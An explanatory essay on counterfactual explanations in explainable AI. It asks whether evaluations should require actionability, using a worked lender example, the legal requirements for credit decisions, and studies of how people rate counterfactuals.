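# Whether and how to include actionability in the evaluation of counterfactual explanations

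## What is a counterfactual explanation, and when can someone act on it?

A counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual, states what changes to an input would have made a model give a different output. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved their loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. Counterfactuals are part of explainable AI, a branch of machine learning research that tries to make models' outputs understandable to people. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use predictive models when they decide on loans, job applications, bail and treatment, and many of these models have too many parameters for anyone to work out the reason for a decision by inspecting them. A counterfactual describes only how the decision depended on the input, not how the model works internally.

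The recipient is the person who is the subject of the decision and receives the explanation. Recipients may like a counterfactual explanation because it seems to suggest something they could do. They may not be able to do it, however, and researchers disagree on how to check this and on whether an evaluation of explanations should include the check. The disagreement is partly about words, since "actionable" has at least five meanings in this literature.

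### Origin

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions. They were writing about a dispute over whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation. They argued that an organisation can explain a decision without explaining the algorithm. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

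Their general definition says that the model would have returned a different score if certain variables had had other values "and all other variables had remained constant". They took the phrase "closest possible world" from philosophers' work on counterfactual conditionals and used it to mean the smallest change to the world that brings the desired outcome. The closest precursor they found in machine learning was a method by David Martens and Foster Provost, which removed words from a web page until a classifier stopped labelling the page as adult content.

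### Finding the nearest counterfactual

Write *x* for the recipient's features (the inputs to the model), *h* for the model's decision and *d* for some measure of distance between two sets of features. The nearest counterfactual is then

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') \neq h(x)$$

Of all the inputs that get a different decision, the counterfactual explanation is the one closest to the recipient's. Wachter and colleagues solved a softer version of this problem that penalizes missing the target output, and they raised the weight of the penalty until the solution's output was close enough to the target. They started the search from several random points and noted that the different solutions could serve as a set of alternatives.

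The choice of *d* strongly affects which counterfactual the search finds. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With plain squared distance, the search proposed a grade average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7, because grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so changing them adds little to the distance. They therefore recommended dividing each absolute change by the feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. The counterfactuals then left grade averages unchanged, but for the two black students in their table they still changed the student's race along with the exam score.

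A made-up lender shows the same machinery with numbers small enough to check by hand. It computes

score = income − 2 × loan + 5 × education + 2.5 × age

with income and loan in thousands of dollars and education on a scale from 1 to 3, and it approves anyone who reaches 100. An applicant aged 30 earns $40,000, asks for $15,000 and has education level 2. The score is 40 − 30 + 10 + 75 = 95, so the lender refuses. Four single changes would each supply the missing 5 points. To compare them, divide each change by the range of the feature: 50 years for age, $100,000 for income, $25,000 for the loan and 2 levels for education.

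| Counterfactual | Change | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | Age 32 instead of 30 | 2/50 = 0.04 |
| B | Income $45,000 instead of $40,000 | 5/100 = 0.05 |
| C | Loan $12,500 instead of $15,000 | 2.5/25 = 0.10 |
| D | Education level 3 instead of 2 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The nearest counterfactual is A, in which the applicant is two years older, because changing age adds the most points per unit of distance. Moving across the full range of age changes the score by 125 points, compared with 100 for income, 50 for the loan and 10 for education. If the age range were 20 years instead of 50, A would have a distance of 0.10 and B would be nearest. With Euclidean distance over the same scaled features, the nearest counterfactual would change every feature, making the applicant about 1.1 years older, with $1,770 more income, a loan $220 smaller and an education level 0.004 higher.

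Results like A also occur with real data. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) used the German Credit dataset, a standard collection of loan applicants, with the same scaling by feature range. For one 32-year-old man whom their model classed as a risk, the nearest counterfactual changed only his age, to 38. In a case study on credit data, *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning* (2022) reports a solution that changes only age, even with added constraints meant to ensure actionability.

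### What researchers usually check

Validity is whether the counterfactual flips the model's output. A, B, C and D are all valid, but an income of $44,000 is not, since it gives 99. Proximity is the distance between the original input and the counterfactual, and sparsity is the number of features changed. For both, a lower value means less change. Each of the four has a sparsity of 1, and the Euclidean solution has a sparsity of 4. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (Verma and colleagues, 2020) repeats the usual argument for sparsity, that people understand shorter explanations more easily, though not everyone accepts it.

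A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles cases found in the data. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, measure one version of plausibility as the average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest neighbours among the training cases. A plausible counterfactual can still be impossible to act on. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, imagine a Middle Eastern PhD student who is denied a US visa to attend a conference. Many students with the same record but a different birthplace get the visa, so a counterfactual that changes the birthplace is plausible, but the student cannot change where they were born.

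Diversity normally describes a set of counterfactuals and how much they differ from one another. The set A to D is diverse, as each member changes a different feature, and Wachter and colleagues already thought that several varied counterfactuals would often help more than the single closest one. (In the study by Liedeker and colleagues the word has another meaning, namely how unrelated the changed features are within one counterfactual. By that definition A to D have no diversity score at all, because it takes at least two changed features to compute one.)

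### States, actions and recourse

A counterfactual describes a state, such as being an applicant with an income of $45,000. An action is what someone does to get into that state, such as asking for a raise, taking evening shifts or changing jobs. Several actions may lead to the same state, and one action may change several features, as when a better-paid job changes both income and length of employment. People can't reach some states directly. For example, they can't set their own credit scores, although paying debts on time tends to raise them. The problem, as Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera summarise it, is that counterfactuals describe the state a person needs to reach but not how to reach it.

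The distance between two states can be a poor measure of the effort needed to get from one to the other. The distance between $40,000 and $45,000 is the same in both directions, but as Karimi and colleagues remark in the survey, spending money is easier than saving it. Researchers who want to represent effort use a cost function, a formula for how hard a set of changes is for a recipient. In practice, many of them use the same distances to define that function.

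Algorithmic recourse, or recourse, is a recipient's ability to reverse an unfavourable automated decision by acting. The term also refers to a recommendation for doing so. The survey distinguishes two questions a rejected loan applicant might ask, which are what profile would have got them the loan and what actions would have given them that profile. An explanation answers the first question and requires only the model. Recommending actions also requires knowing how the features influence each other in the world, which is much harder to find out. The vast majority of the more than 50 technical papers in the survey's overview generate explanations. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a thesis, still makes the same distinction.

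### Five questions inside one word

In its full sense, actionability is the degree to which a recipient can use an explanation to identify and carry out steps that change the decision. Few papers use the term this broadly. Someone who calls counterfactual B actionable may be claiming that income is the kind of feature that may change, that this applicant could earn $45,000, that the applicant would be willing to do what that requires, that the applicant can tell from the statement what to do, or that doing it would get the loan approved. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true.

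In its most common technical meaning, a feature is actionable if it is allowed to change at all. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) equates actionable features with those that "can be mutated". An immutable feature is one that a method's designers declare unchangeable, and the usual example is birthplace. *RealAC* (2025) defines actionability more broadly, requiring changes to be feasible, ethical and in line with the user's constraints, but implements it as a list of zeros and ones that marks each feature as free or fixed.

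Whether A counts as actionable depends on how age is declared. *ElliCE* (2026) treats age as immutable in an example from German Credit, which rules A out. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera treat age as actionable as long as it only goes up, so A passes. The data cannot show which rule is right. According to *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ordinary datasets without a time dimension rarely reveal whether a feature can change, in which direction or how fast, so somebody has to annotate the features by hand. A even has an advantage, since the applicant will satisfy it without doing anything. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) describe a man who could win a raise through six months of gruelling work, or wait six months and qualify anyway. Likewise,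 B would be pointless if it took this applicant two years.

*Could this person change it?* A feature that people can generally change may be fixed for an individual. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, relay the common view that asking for a smaller loan is more actionable than mending a long-standing bad credit rating, which favors C. But if the applicant needs the $15,000 to buy a used van for work, a loan of $12,500 is not enough. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, make this point about both loan amount and income, and call the limits on what a given person can change hard constraints. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) uses the related word "control" and gives income as an example of something an applicant controls and country of residence as an example of something they don't,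 though some people can surely change their country of residence but not their income.

People may be unwilling to make a change that they are able to make. An applicant might be able to work every weekend for $5,000 and refuse to. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) secures what it calls actionability by letting users name the features they are willing to change. *FOCUS* (2019) argues that the affected individual, not the developer, should decide what is actionable, because how much people can change their spending, for example, depends entirely on their situation. Budde and colleagues treat preferences and perceived difficulty as soft constraints, but their own example blurs the line between preference and ability. In it, someone could raise their income easily, but by 10% at most. For the applicant here, that means an income of $44,000 and a score of 99, so a supposedly soft constraint rules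 B out.

*Can they tell what to do?* This question concerns the explanation rather than the feature. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, call an explanation actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. B gives a target income but leaves the applicant to work out how to reach it. A directive explanation, which names the steps to take as well as the state to reach, might add that the lender counts documented overtime as income and that six months of payslips are enough proof. For C, the bare counterfactual is nearly a directive already, because the applicant only has to fill in the form again with a smaller number.

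Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, extend this meaning much further. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers and catalogued 60 actions that people would take with information from an AI system. These include phoning a pharmacist and purely mental changes, such as coming to trust the system more. The doctors and teachers use such systems to make decisions about patients and students, so their actions need not involve changing anyone's features.

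*Would doing it work?* Validity guarantees only that the change would alter the model's decision if everything else stayed constant. Suppose the applicant pursues D, studies for two years and cuts back on paid work, so that income falls to $30,000. Education adds 5 points, the two years add another 5, the lost income takes away 10, and the score is 95 again. Wachter and colleagues recognised that such side effects could make a counterfactual a poor guide to behaviour. They also noted that the lender might change its model in the meantime, and suggested that organisations could promise by contract to honour a counterfactual for a set period.

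### The neighbouring words

Researchers do not use "feasibility", "mutability" and "plausibility" consistently. Feasibility is best reserved for whether a proposed change is realistic for the recipient, which makes it one part of actionability. The survey by Karimi and colleagues uses both feasibility and actionability to mean the set of actions the individual is able to perform. *FACE* (Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2019) calls a counterfactual feasible and actionable if a path through well-populated regions of the data connects it to the recipient. Whether such a path exists depends on other applicants' data, so it may or may not indicate what the recipient can do. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (2021) likewise describes counterfactuals nearer to the training data as more actionable, but it also lists actionability as a separate property that concerns birthplace and race.

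Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera class a credit score as mutable but non-actionable, because it changes only when other variables change. A method that checks only mutability will therefore allow "raise your credit score" as a recommendation.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use "actionable" in two ways. They first call counterfactuals in general actionable because they identify what to change, but later say that an individual counterfactual is not actionable if it changes race or age. They also describe a counterfactual much like D, in which a person gets a Master's degree without getting any older, as actionable but not feasible. The survey uses those two words as synonyms, so by its definitions the description is contradictory.

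## Should every counterfactual be judged by whether someone can act on it?

People who want evaluations to include actionability usually have in mind a rejected applicant who needs the loan or the job. If an evaluation ignores that need, useless advice can score highest. At the made-up lender, for example, advice to be two years older scores better on the usual metrics than advice to earn $5,000 more.

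Opponents do not dispute this, but they object that people want more from a counterfactual than advice, and that selecting counterfactuals for their usefulness as advice can hide the reasons for the decision.

### Recourse and long-term plans

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, argue that recourse protects people's ability to plan their lives. People reach most of their goals through a series of steps, each making the next possible. In one of their examples, someone needs a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to take care of a family. If the lender refuses the loan, the whole plan is at risk, and people can sensibly make such plans only if they have some expectation of being able to recover when a step fails. Many people have little room to absorb a setback. In a New Jersey study they cite, 42% of people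 with a suspended driving licence reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those reported being unable to find another.

They take the idea of a modally robust good from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Such a good delivers a benefit across a range of possible situations, not only in the actual one. A friend, for example, is on your side now and would still be on your side if things went badly. They argue that recourse works the same way, because a person who has it can reverse this refusal and knows they could reverse others. They add an argument from dignity for readers who do not share Pettit's focus on consequences. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition base dignity on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life. To exercise that capacity in a society full of automated decisions, people have to know what it would take to get a different result.

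This is a good argument that people need recourse, but not that every counterfactual has to supply it. An appeal to a human reviewer may also let someone reverse a decision. The argument also depends heavily on what people know. An applicant who learns that a lender will never approve someone of their age can stop applying there and plan without the loan. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) make this reply in *Explanation Hacking*, saying that people can plan better when they know which possibilities are closed to them.

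Venkatasubramanian and Alfano count a feature as actionable only if the person can change it and it is, or should be, relevant to the decision. If a hiring tool favoured people named Jared, an applicant could legally change their name, but Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would class this as manipulation of the tool and not as recourse. An evaluator who follows them therefore has to judge the model's criteria as well as the applicant's options. An auditor would probably be most interested in the counterfactual that the applicant would have got an interview if their name were Jared, even though it isn't actionable under this definition.

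*From Explaining to Enabling* (Fernandes Machado and Huang, 2026) extends the argument to insurance, requiring that explanations of premiums change only what the policyholder controls. Policyholders want to know what would lower their premium, but most explanation tools in the industry show only which features influence the model. Fernandes Machado and Huang also object on moral grounds that suggesting a change of gender can hold people responsible for who they are instead of what they do.

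Their results also show that an actionable recommendation can still be unreliable. For one holder of flood insurance in Florida, moving the insured contents to the upper floors lowered the predicted loss ratio (a measure of how costly the claims will be) from 0.46 to 0.31. A person can do this, but the model had so little information for the new profile that its 80% upper bound was 0.56, worse than the original prediction. On a synthetic dataset of driving records, between 0.2% and 3.8% of the recommendations from four methods passed a reliability check at 80% confidence.

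### Understanding and contesting

Wachter and colleagues named three aims for explanations: helping people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one in future. Only the last requires that the person can make the change the counterfactual describes.

Contesting a decision is also a way of acting, but it changes the file or the reviewer's mind, not the person's circumstances. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who is told that a low income led to the refusal and notices that the lender has the wrong figure. Without that explanation, the applicant might have to check tens of thousands of items, because the GDPR's right to correct data does not require the organisation to say which data mattered. Immutable features can also be recorded wrongly. Suppose the made-up applicant is really 32 and the lender's file has the wrong year of birth. Counterfactual A, which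 seemed the least sensible of the four, is then the most useful, because it identifies the entry to correct and the applicant can have the loan at once.

Checking for errors and planning a change call for different mathematics. One reason Wachter and colleagues gave for not modelling how features influence each other was that people would use counterfactuals to look for errors. A clerk who mistypes someone's age doesn't change their income, so it makes sense to vary one feature and hold the others constant when checking a file. Someone planning two years of study can't assume the other features will stay constant, because their income may fall in the meantime.

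They also wanted organisations to give counterfactuals for favourable decisions. An approved applicant has nothing to reverse, but may want to know how far their income could have fallen before the lender would have refused them.

Discrimination is the example that critics of an actionability requirement care about most. Suppose the lender gives men 5 extra points and the applicant with 95 points is a woman. "You would have been approved if you were a man" is valid and changes one feature. She cannot follow it as advice, but she can take it to a lawyer or a regulator. If the designers have declared gender immutable, the search will instead return the four counterfactuals about age, income, loan and education. All four are true, but she will not find out that a man with the same application would have got the loan.

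Something similar would have happened in the law school experiment by Wachter and colleagues. The counterfactuals for black students changed their race as well as their exam scores. With race fixed, the search could only have proposed changes to exam scores and earlier grades. Wachter and colleagues also point out that if the nearest counterfactual changes someone's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. If it leaves race alone, the treatment may still depend on race, because a counterfactual describes only some of the things a decision depends on. A filter for actionable changes therefore removes the counterfactuals that would reveal a dependence on race, leaving only those that can't settle the question.

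The discrimination example has limits. Wachter and colleagues think that large-scale statistical analysis is a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions, and they note that a dependence on race does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. A model that never receives gender as an input can still disadvantage women through other features, and then no counterfactual will mention gender. Some philosophers, including Kasirzadeh, doubt that it makes sense to imagine a person with a different gender and everything else unchanged. However, changing the gender entry in the file and running the model again is well defined, and it is enough to show that the model uses that entry.

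### Advice that hides the reason

The problem extends beyond race and gender to age. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan. The bank could say that it would have approved someone five to ten years younger, or that it would have approved the applicant with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. They stipulate that age weighed most in the decision and that the counterfactual about age was the closest. The counterfactual about debt and income gives the applicant something to do, but leaves them with a false idea of why the bank refused.

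Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan raised this worry earlier in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. An explanation that selects the features that are easiest to change may conceal that the decision depended on an immutable characteristic, and people may believe that they could have controlled the outcome. They argue that if the goal is to tell people what counted against them, the features that are hard or impossible to change may be the ones to mention.

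Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, conclude that recourse is not a kind of explanation. A counterfactual about age can explain a decision even though people can't change their age, while one about debt can offer recourse but explain little. They mention that on data from COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, race was among the features that most often reversed a classification, so filtering out counterfactuals that people can't act on would hide a lot there.

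They instead compare recourse to the problem that recommender systems solve, which is picking the few options that suit a particular user from a very large number. The most suitable option may be far from the model's decision boundary, and a counterfactual may not be the best way to present it. They propose Amartya Sen's capability approach as an ethical standard. It asks what people have a real opportunity to do or be, beyond what is formally open to them. For example, anyone may enrol in a degree course, but the made-up applicant has a real opportunity to reach education level 3 only with enough money and time. They therefore want to evaluate the actionability of recommendations, and to do so more strictly than most methods do.

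Advice to the recipient also implies something about who is responsible. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh illustrate this with a fire that spread through an apartment building because the developer had used flammable materials in breach of safety rules. A landlord who wanted to offer the tenants recourse could tell them that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and installed fountains there. This may be true, and the tenants could follow the advice in their next apartment, but it is absurd as an explanation. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that the case is silly, but they use it to argue that giving advice on how to satisfy a model means assuming that the model is fair and works properly.

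The analogy works because the developer broke a rule. If a lender refuses someone who really could not repay, telling them to reduce their debts doesn't deflect blame from anyone, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that the responsibility sometimes lies with the applicant. Budde and colleagues, who develop methods for recourse, share part of the worry. They write that general rules about what people can change move the burden onto individuals and may make structural constraints look like personal shortcomings. But they still support recourse, and conclude that methods should use each person's own account of what they can change, alongside broader social measures.

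A complex model may have thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision, and somebody has to choose one. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A company could look for counterfactuals that conceal a bias, or give incompatible ones to different people. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think recourse makes this worse, since "feasible" and "actionable" involve so many judgement calls that a motivated choice is easy to defend.

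Barocas and colleagues describe a plausible case in which a lender chooses counterfactuals for its own profit. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans, so a counterfactual has to target a particular rate, and the lender could choose the one that earns it the most. It might tell an applicant that a higher income would get them a loan, without saying that this loan is expensive and that they would need to pay off debts to get a cheap one.

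Both works argue about what companies could do, but neither shows that lenders do it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh say that hacking threatens all counterfactual methods, which would include their own alternative. They want explanations to aim at understanding and to reveal the "core" dependencies of a decision, and they would allow physically impossible changes if the model allows them. They suggest looking for features that matter consistently across many applicants but do not offer a method. One of their candidates for finding the core is closeness to the decision boundary, which depends on how the designers scale the features. The nearest counterfactual for the made-up applicant changes age if ages span 50 years, but changes income if ages span 20. A designer could therefore avoid naming age by choosing the scale, without using a filter.

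### What the evaluator cannot see

A more practical objection is that lenders and researchers do not know enough to judge what is actionable. Barocas and colleagues give several examples. A person who changes jobs to raise their income resets their length of employment, and if the model counts that too, the lender may refuse them again. Someone told only about income and debt would not know to stay in their job. Another person may want to move to an employer with better health insurance, so advice to stay would be bad for them even if it would get them the loan. Models may also favour two to four years in a job but penalise five, so a person who stays too long ends up worse off.

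To take all this into account, a lender would have to know whether the applicant is ill, has a new baby or plans to go back to school. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's lives to help them run their own lives. They think the paradox can sometimes be overcome. People tell lawyers private things and follow their advice without losing autonomy, but lawyers, unlike lenders, have a duty to act in their clients' interest.

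Offering applicants several counterfactuals avoids some of the prying, because they can choose among them using what they know about themselves. But each additional counterfactual reveals a little more about the model, so companies that want to keep it secret may refuse to provide several.

An evaluation that leaves out actionability still makes assumptions about effort through its distance measure, so it isn't neutral. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a year on the job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. Neither figure comes from asking anyone how hard it is to earn the money. The difficulty of judging actionability is therefore a reason to be modest about the results and to check the advice that methods already produce.

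### What the law asks for

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons when they deny credit. In the wording Barocas and colleagues quoted in 2019, "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded", and the lender must disclose the actual reasons. The regulation has no exception for factors the applicant cannot change. The reasons on its sample form include a bankruptcy, which nobody can undo, and insufficient income, which some people can change.

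The lender also does not have to make the reasons easy to act on. According to the official commentary, a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Congress expected applicants to benefit from learning where their credit status was deficient, but the law requires lenders to disclose reasons, not to give advice.

The commentary suggests a way for lenders to find the principal reasons, and this method shows how much those reasons can differ from an actionable counterfactual. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of applicants who just passed. Suppose that those who just passed at the made-up lender are on average 38 years old, earn $42,000, ask for $23,000 and have an education level of 1.8.

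| Feature | Applicant's points | Average points of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 75 | 95 | −20 |
| Income | 40 | 42 | −2 |
| Loan | −30 | −46 | +16 |
| Education | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| Total | 95 | 100 | −5 |

By this method age is the principal reason, and the notice has to include it. The size of the loan counted in the applicant's favour, because they asked for less than most people who succeeded. Yet counterfactual C advises them to ask for less still. C remains valid, but it tells the applicant only how to get past the threshold, while the comparison shows where they fell behind other people. If the notice mentioned only the loan, it would be actionable and it would break the rule. (The commentary does not insist on this method, and with a different comparison group another feature could come out on top.)

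Age also shows why a reason that nobody can change may be worth knowing. Regulation B lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but not to the disadvantage of applicants aged 62 or over. If Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's imagined 65-year-old lived in the United States, the counterfactual about age, unlike the one about debt, would point to a probable violation of the law.

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the EU's GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of individual decisions and gave little support to any of their three aims. The EU Court of Justice has since read the law more generously. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and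 principles actually used to reach the result from their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. It suggested that telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result could be enough.

This comes close to asking for a counterfactual explanation. But the court tied the right to people's ability to express their view of a decision and to contest it, and they can do both without being able to change the data. The judgment would not support a company that wanted to tell people only about changes within their power. The law sets a minimum, and organisations can add advice. Wachter and colleagues report that European data protection authorities have described tips on lowering an insurance premium as useful.

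### When nobody can act, or somebody else can

Some counterfactuals do not recommend a change to anyone. Models trained on a well-known dataset classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous by features such as odour and cap colour, and researchers have used the dataset to collect people's ratings of counterfactuals. One counterfactual might be that the model would have classified a certain mushroom as edible if it had no smell. This describes how the model classifies mushrooms, but washing off the smell would not make the mushroom safe to eat. A forager can use the explanation to decide whether to trust the classification, and whether the change is feasible is irrelevant to that decision.

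Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou argue in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* that whether a counterfactual must be actionable depends on its use. For guiding a user, they require counterfactuals to be both actionable and plausible. For understanding a system, they require only plausibility, so that an engineer sees how the model treats realistic cases. For finding vulnerabilities, they require neither, because a security engineer wants to know what happens when someone leaves a field blank or enters nonsense. They object to restricting the search to actionable counterfactuals, though these may still turn up in every use.

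Their example of an audit shows the drawback of this restriction. In one counterfactual, a loan applicant would need $10,000 more income. In another, $1,000 more would be enough if the applicant's gender were also different. An engineer who sees both can suspect that the model applies different standards to the two genders, but would have no reason to suspect this from the first alone, which is the only actionable one.

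Some researchers ask about actionability anyway. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had language models rewrite texts until a classifier changed its label. They took ten news articles from a dataset with the topics world, sports, business and science, and asked three people to rate the rewritten versions on a six-point scale. One statement they rated was that the counterfactual "provides actions that are practical, realistic, and actionable". The raters preferred the paper's method to two others on this criterion. It is unclear how they understood the statement, since no one in a sports article is trying to get it classified as business news. They may have been rating how natural the text sounded. The comparison is also weak because it used only three raters and ten articles.

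Whether a counterfactual about text is useful as advice depends on who receives it. Martens and Provost studied web pages that a classifier had labelled as adult content. A page's owner could delete the words in question and perhaps get the label removed, but the same edit would be useless as advice to a parent who only wanted to know why a filter had blocked the page.

In other cases, someone other than the person described by the data can act. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict the risk of diabetes in women of Pima heritage. According to one of the resulting counterfactuals, a woman's score would be 0.51 if her serum insulin two hours after a glucose test were 154.3. She cannot set that level herself, but a doctor might be able to influence it with treatment. The counterfactual cannot show whether this would lower her risk or only her score. Wachter and colleagues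 suggested that counterfactuals from an accurate causal model might eventually help doctors choose between interventions, though they did not think counterfactuals need such a model to be useful.

Suppose a company's model predicts that an employee will resign, and the prediction would change if she worked less overtime. She may have no say over her hours, while her manager could cut them. Overtime might then belong on a list of immutable features for the employee, but that list would be wrong for the manager. Their interests may also differ. Moving her to another office might be easy for the manager but double her commute. An evaluation of the counterfactual therefore has to specify who would act, and it may also need to consider the burden on the person affected.

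### Separate scores for separate purposes

The natural compromise is to make actionability a criterion when an explanation is meant to guide someone's actions, and to report it separately from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model's decision depended on. Validity is only a minimal form of faithfulness. Both counterfactuals for the 65-year-old are valid, but by stipulation the one about age names the main reason and the one about debt leaves it out. If an evaluator averaged faithfulness and actionability into a single score, the two counterfactuals might come out equal, and the score would not show how they differ.

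Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues support the part of this position about purposes. Separating the scores also fits Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's argument that choosing a recommendation and explaining a decision are different tasks.

The best objection, I think, would come from the rejected applicant.

This applicant does not know which purpose the developers had in mind. A person who reads that $5,000 more income would have got them the loan is likely to take it as advice, even if the lender meant only to describe its model. If developers are allowed to declare that their explanations serve understanding, nobody will check whether the changes are possible, and people may spend months on a change the developers never meant to suggest. One reader may also have several purposes at once, wanting to know why the lender refused, whether the file is correct and what to do next.

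The objection is strong for letters to applicants but weak for counterfactuals about mushrooms or in audits, which nobody will mistake for advice. It suggests that evaluators should base their judgment on who will read the explanation and what they will probably do with it, whatever the developers intended. A lender could address the objection by sending two labelled statements. The made-up lender could write that age counted most against the applicant, and then that it would approve a loan of $12,500. An evaluator would check whether age was the main reason and whether this applicant could manage with the smaller loan.

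For some people, the second statement will be empty. Budde and colleagues found that once individuals can rule out features they cannot change, a method can no longer find recourse for everyone. An applicant who needs the full $15,000, cannot earn more and has no time to study can only wait. An evaluation that required an actionable counterfactual in every case would penalise a method for correctly reporting that this applicant has none.

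## Do people value counterfactuals more when they can act on them?

The arguments so far assume that rejected applicants want advice they can follow. Several research groups have checked this by showing people counterfactuals and asking what they think of them. People tend to rate counterfactuals higher when they consider them actionable, but it is hard to tell whether actionability is the reason. In one experiment, people found a bank less attractive when it gave the more actionable of two recommendations.

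All of these results concern perceived actionability, which is how actionable people say an explanation is. Participants imagined the situations and did not have to carry out the advice.

### Thirty scenarios and eight ratings

In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues present CounterEval, a public dataset of people's ratings, and use it to train language models to predict such ratings. They created 30 short scenarios from the output of counterfactual algorithms on standard datasets, including one about income and one about diabetes. In one scenario, a 31-year-old divorced woman with a high-school education works 20 hours a week and earns less than average. According to the counterfactual, she must get a Bachelor's degree to earn more than average.

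They edited some scenarios so that the set would include both good and bad counterfactuals. To vary feasibility, they included changes of age, a drop in education level, and pay rises of 1,000 and 10,000. Other scenarios recommended a change of gender, to represent unfair advice, or suggested things that were unlikely to work.

They recruited 206 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and excluded 10 of them for careless answers. One sign of carelessness was rating a change of birthplace as feasible. The remaining 196 each rated all 30 scenarios. The questionnaire took 42 minutes on average.

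Participants rated each scenario on eight criteria, all but one on a scale from 1 to 6. For feasibility, they rated the statement "The actions suggested by the explanation are practical, realistic to implement and actionable". For trust, the statement was "I believe that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome", and for overall satisfaction it was "This scenario effectively explains how to reach a different outcome". The other five criteria were consistency, completeness, understandability, fairness and complexity.

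Feasibility and trust therefore cover two of the five meanings of "actionable": whether the person could make the change and whether it would work. No statement covers whether the person would be willing to make it.

Average feasibility ratings ranged from 1.34 for the least feasible scenario to 5.11 for the most feasible, and participants largely agreed on how feasible each scenario was. But they were all judging the same imaginary people and knew only a few facts about each. Whether the 31-year-old could study for a degree depends on her savings, her children and how far she lives from a college, none of which the scenario mentions. People who agree about her might still give different answers if asked whether they could study for a degree themselves.

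### What goes with satisfaction

In a follow-up paper, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) used linear regression to find the weights with which the other seven ratings best predict the satisfaction rating. They then repeated the regression without feasibility and trust.

| Rating | Coefficient, all seven ratings | Coefficient, without feasibility and trust |
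|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.362 | – |
| Feasibility | 0.358 | – |
| Completeness | 0.170 | 0.413 |
| Complexity | 0.080 | 0.096 |
| Consistency | 0.067 | 0.322 |
| Fairness | 0.017 | 0.182 |
| Understandability | −0.069 | −0.082 |
| R² | 0.757 | 0.580 |

If two people give a scenario the same ratings except for feasibility, which one rates 2 and the other 5, the model predicts that the second person's satisfaction will be about 1.1 points higher (3 × 0.358). The model accounted for 75.7% of the variation in satisfaction (R²) with all seven ratings, and 58.0% without feasibility and trust. When fitted to 24 of the scenarios, the full model accounted for 72.1% of the variation in the other six. Domnich and colleagues conclude that feasibility and trust matter most for satisfying users, and they advise developers to make sure that counterfactuals look realistic to users.

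This may be right, but the wording of the satisfaction statement makes the result hard to avoid. A counterfactual that nobody can carry out is a poor explanation of "how to reach a different outcome", however well it explains the decision. A woman who learns that a man with her application would have got the loan may think this is the most important thing she could have found out, but she would still have to disagree that it explains how she can get a different outcome. The ratings therefore can't settle whether explanations should offer understanding or advice, because the satisfaction statement is worded as if they should offer advice.

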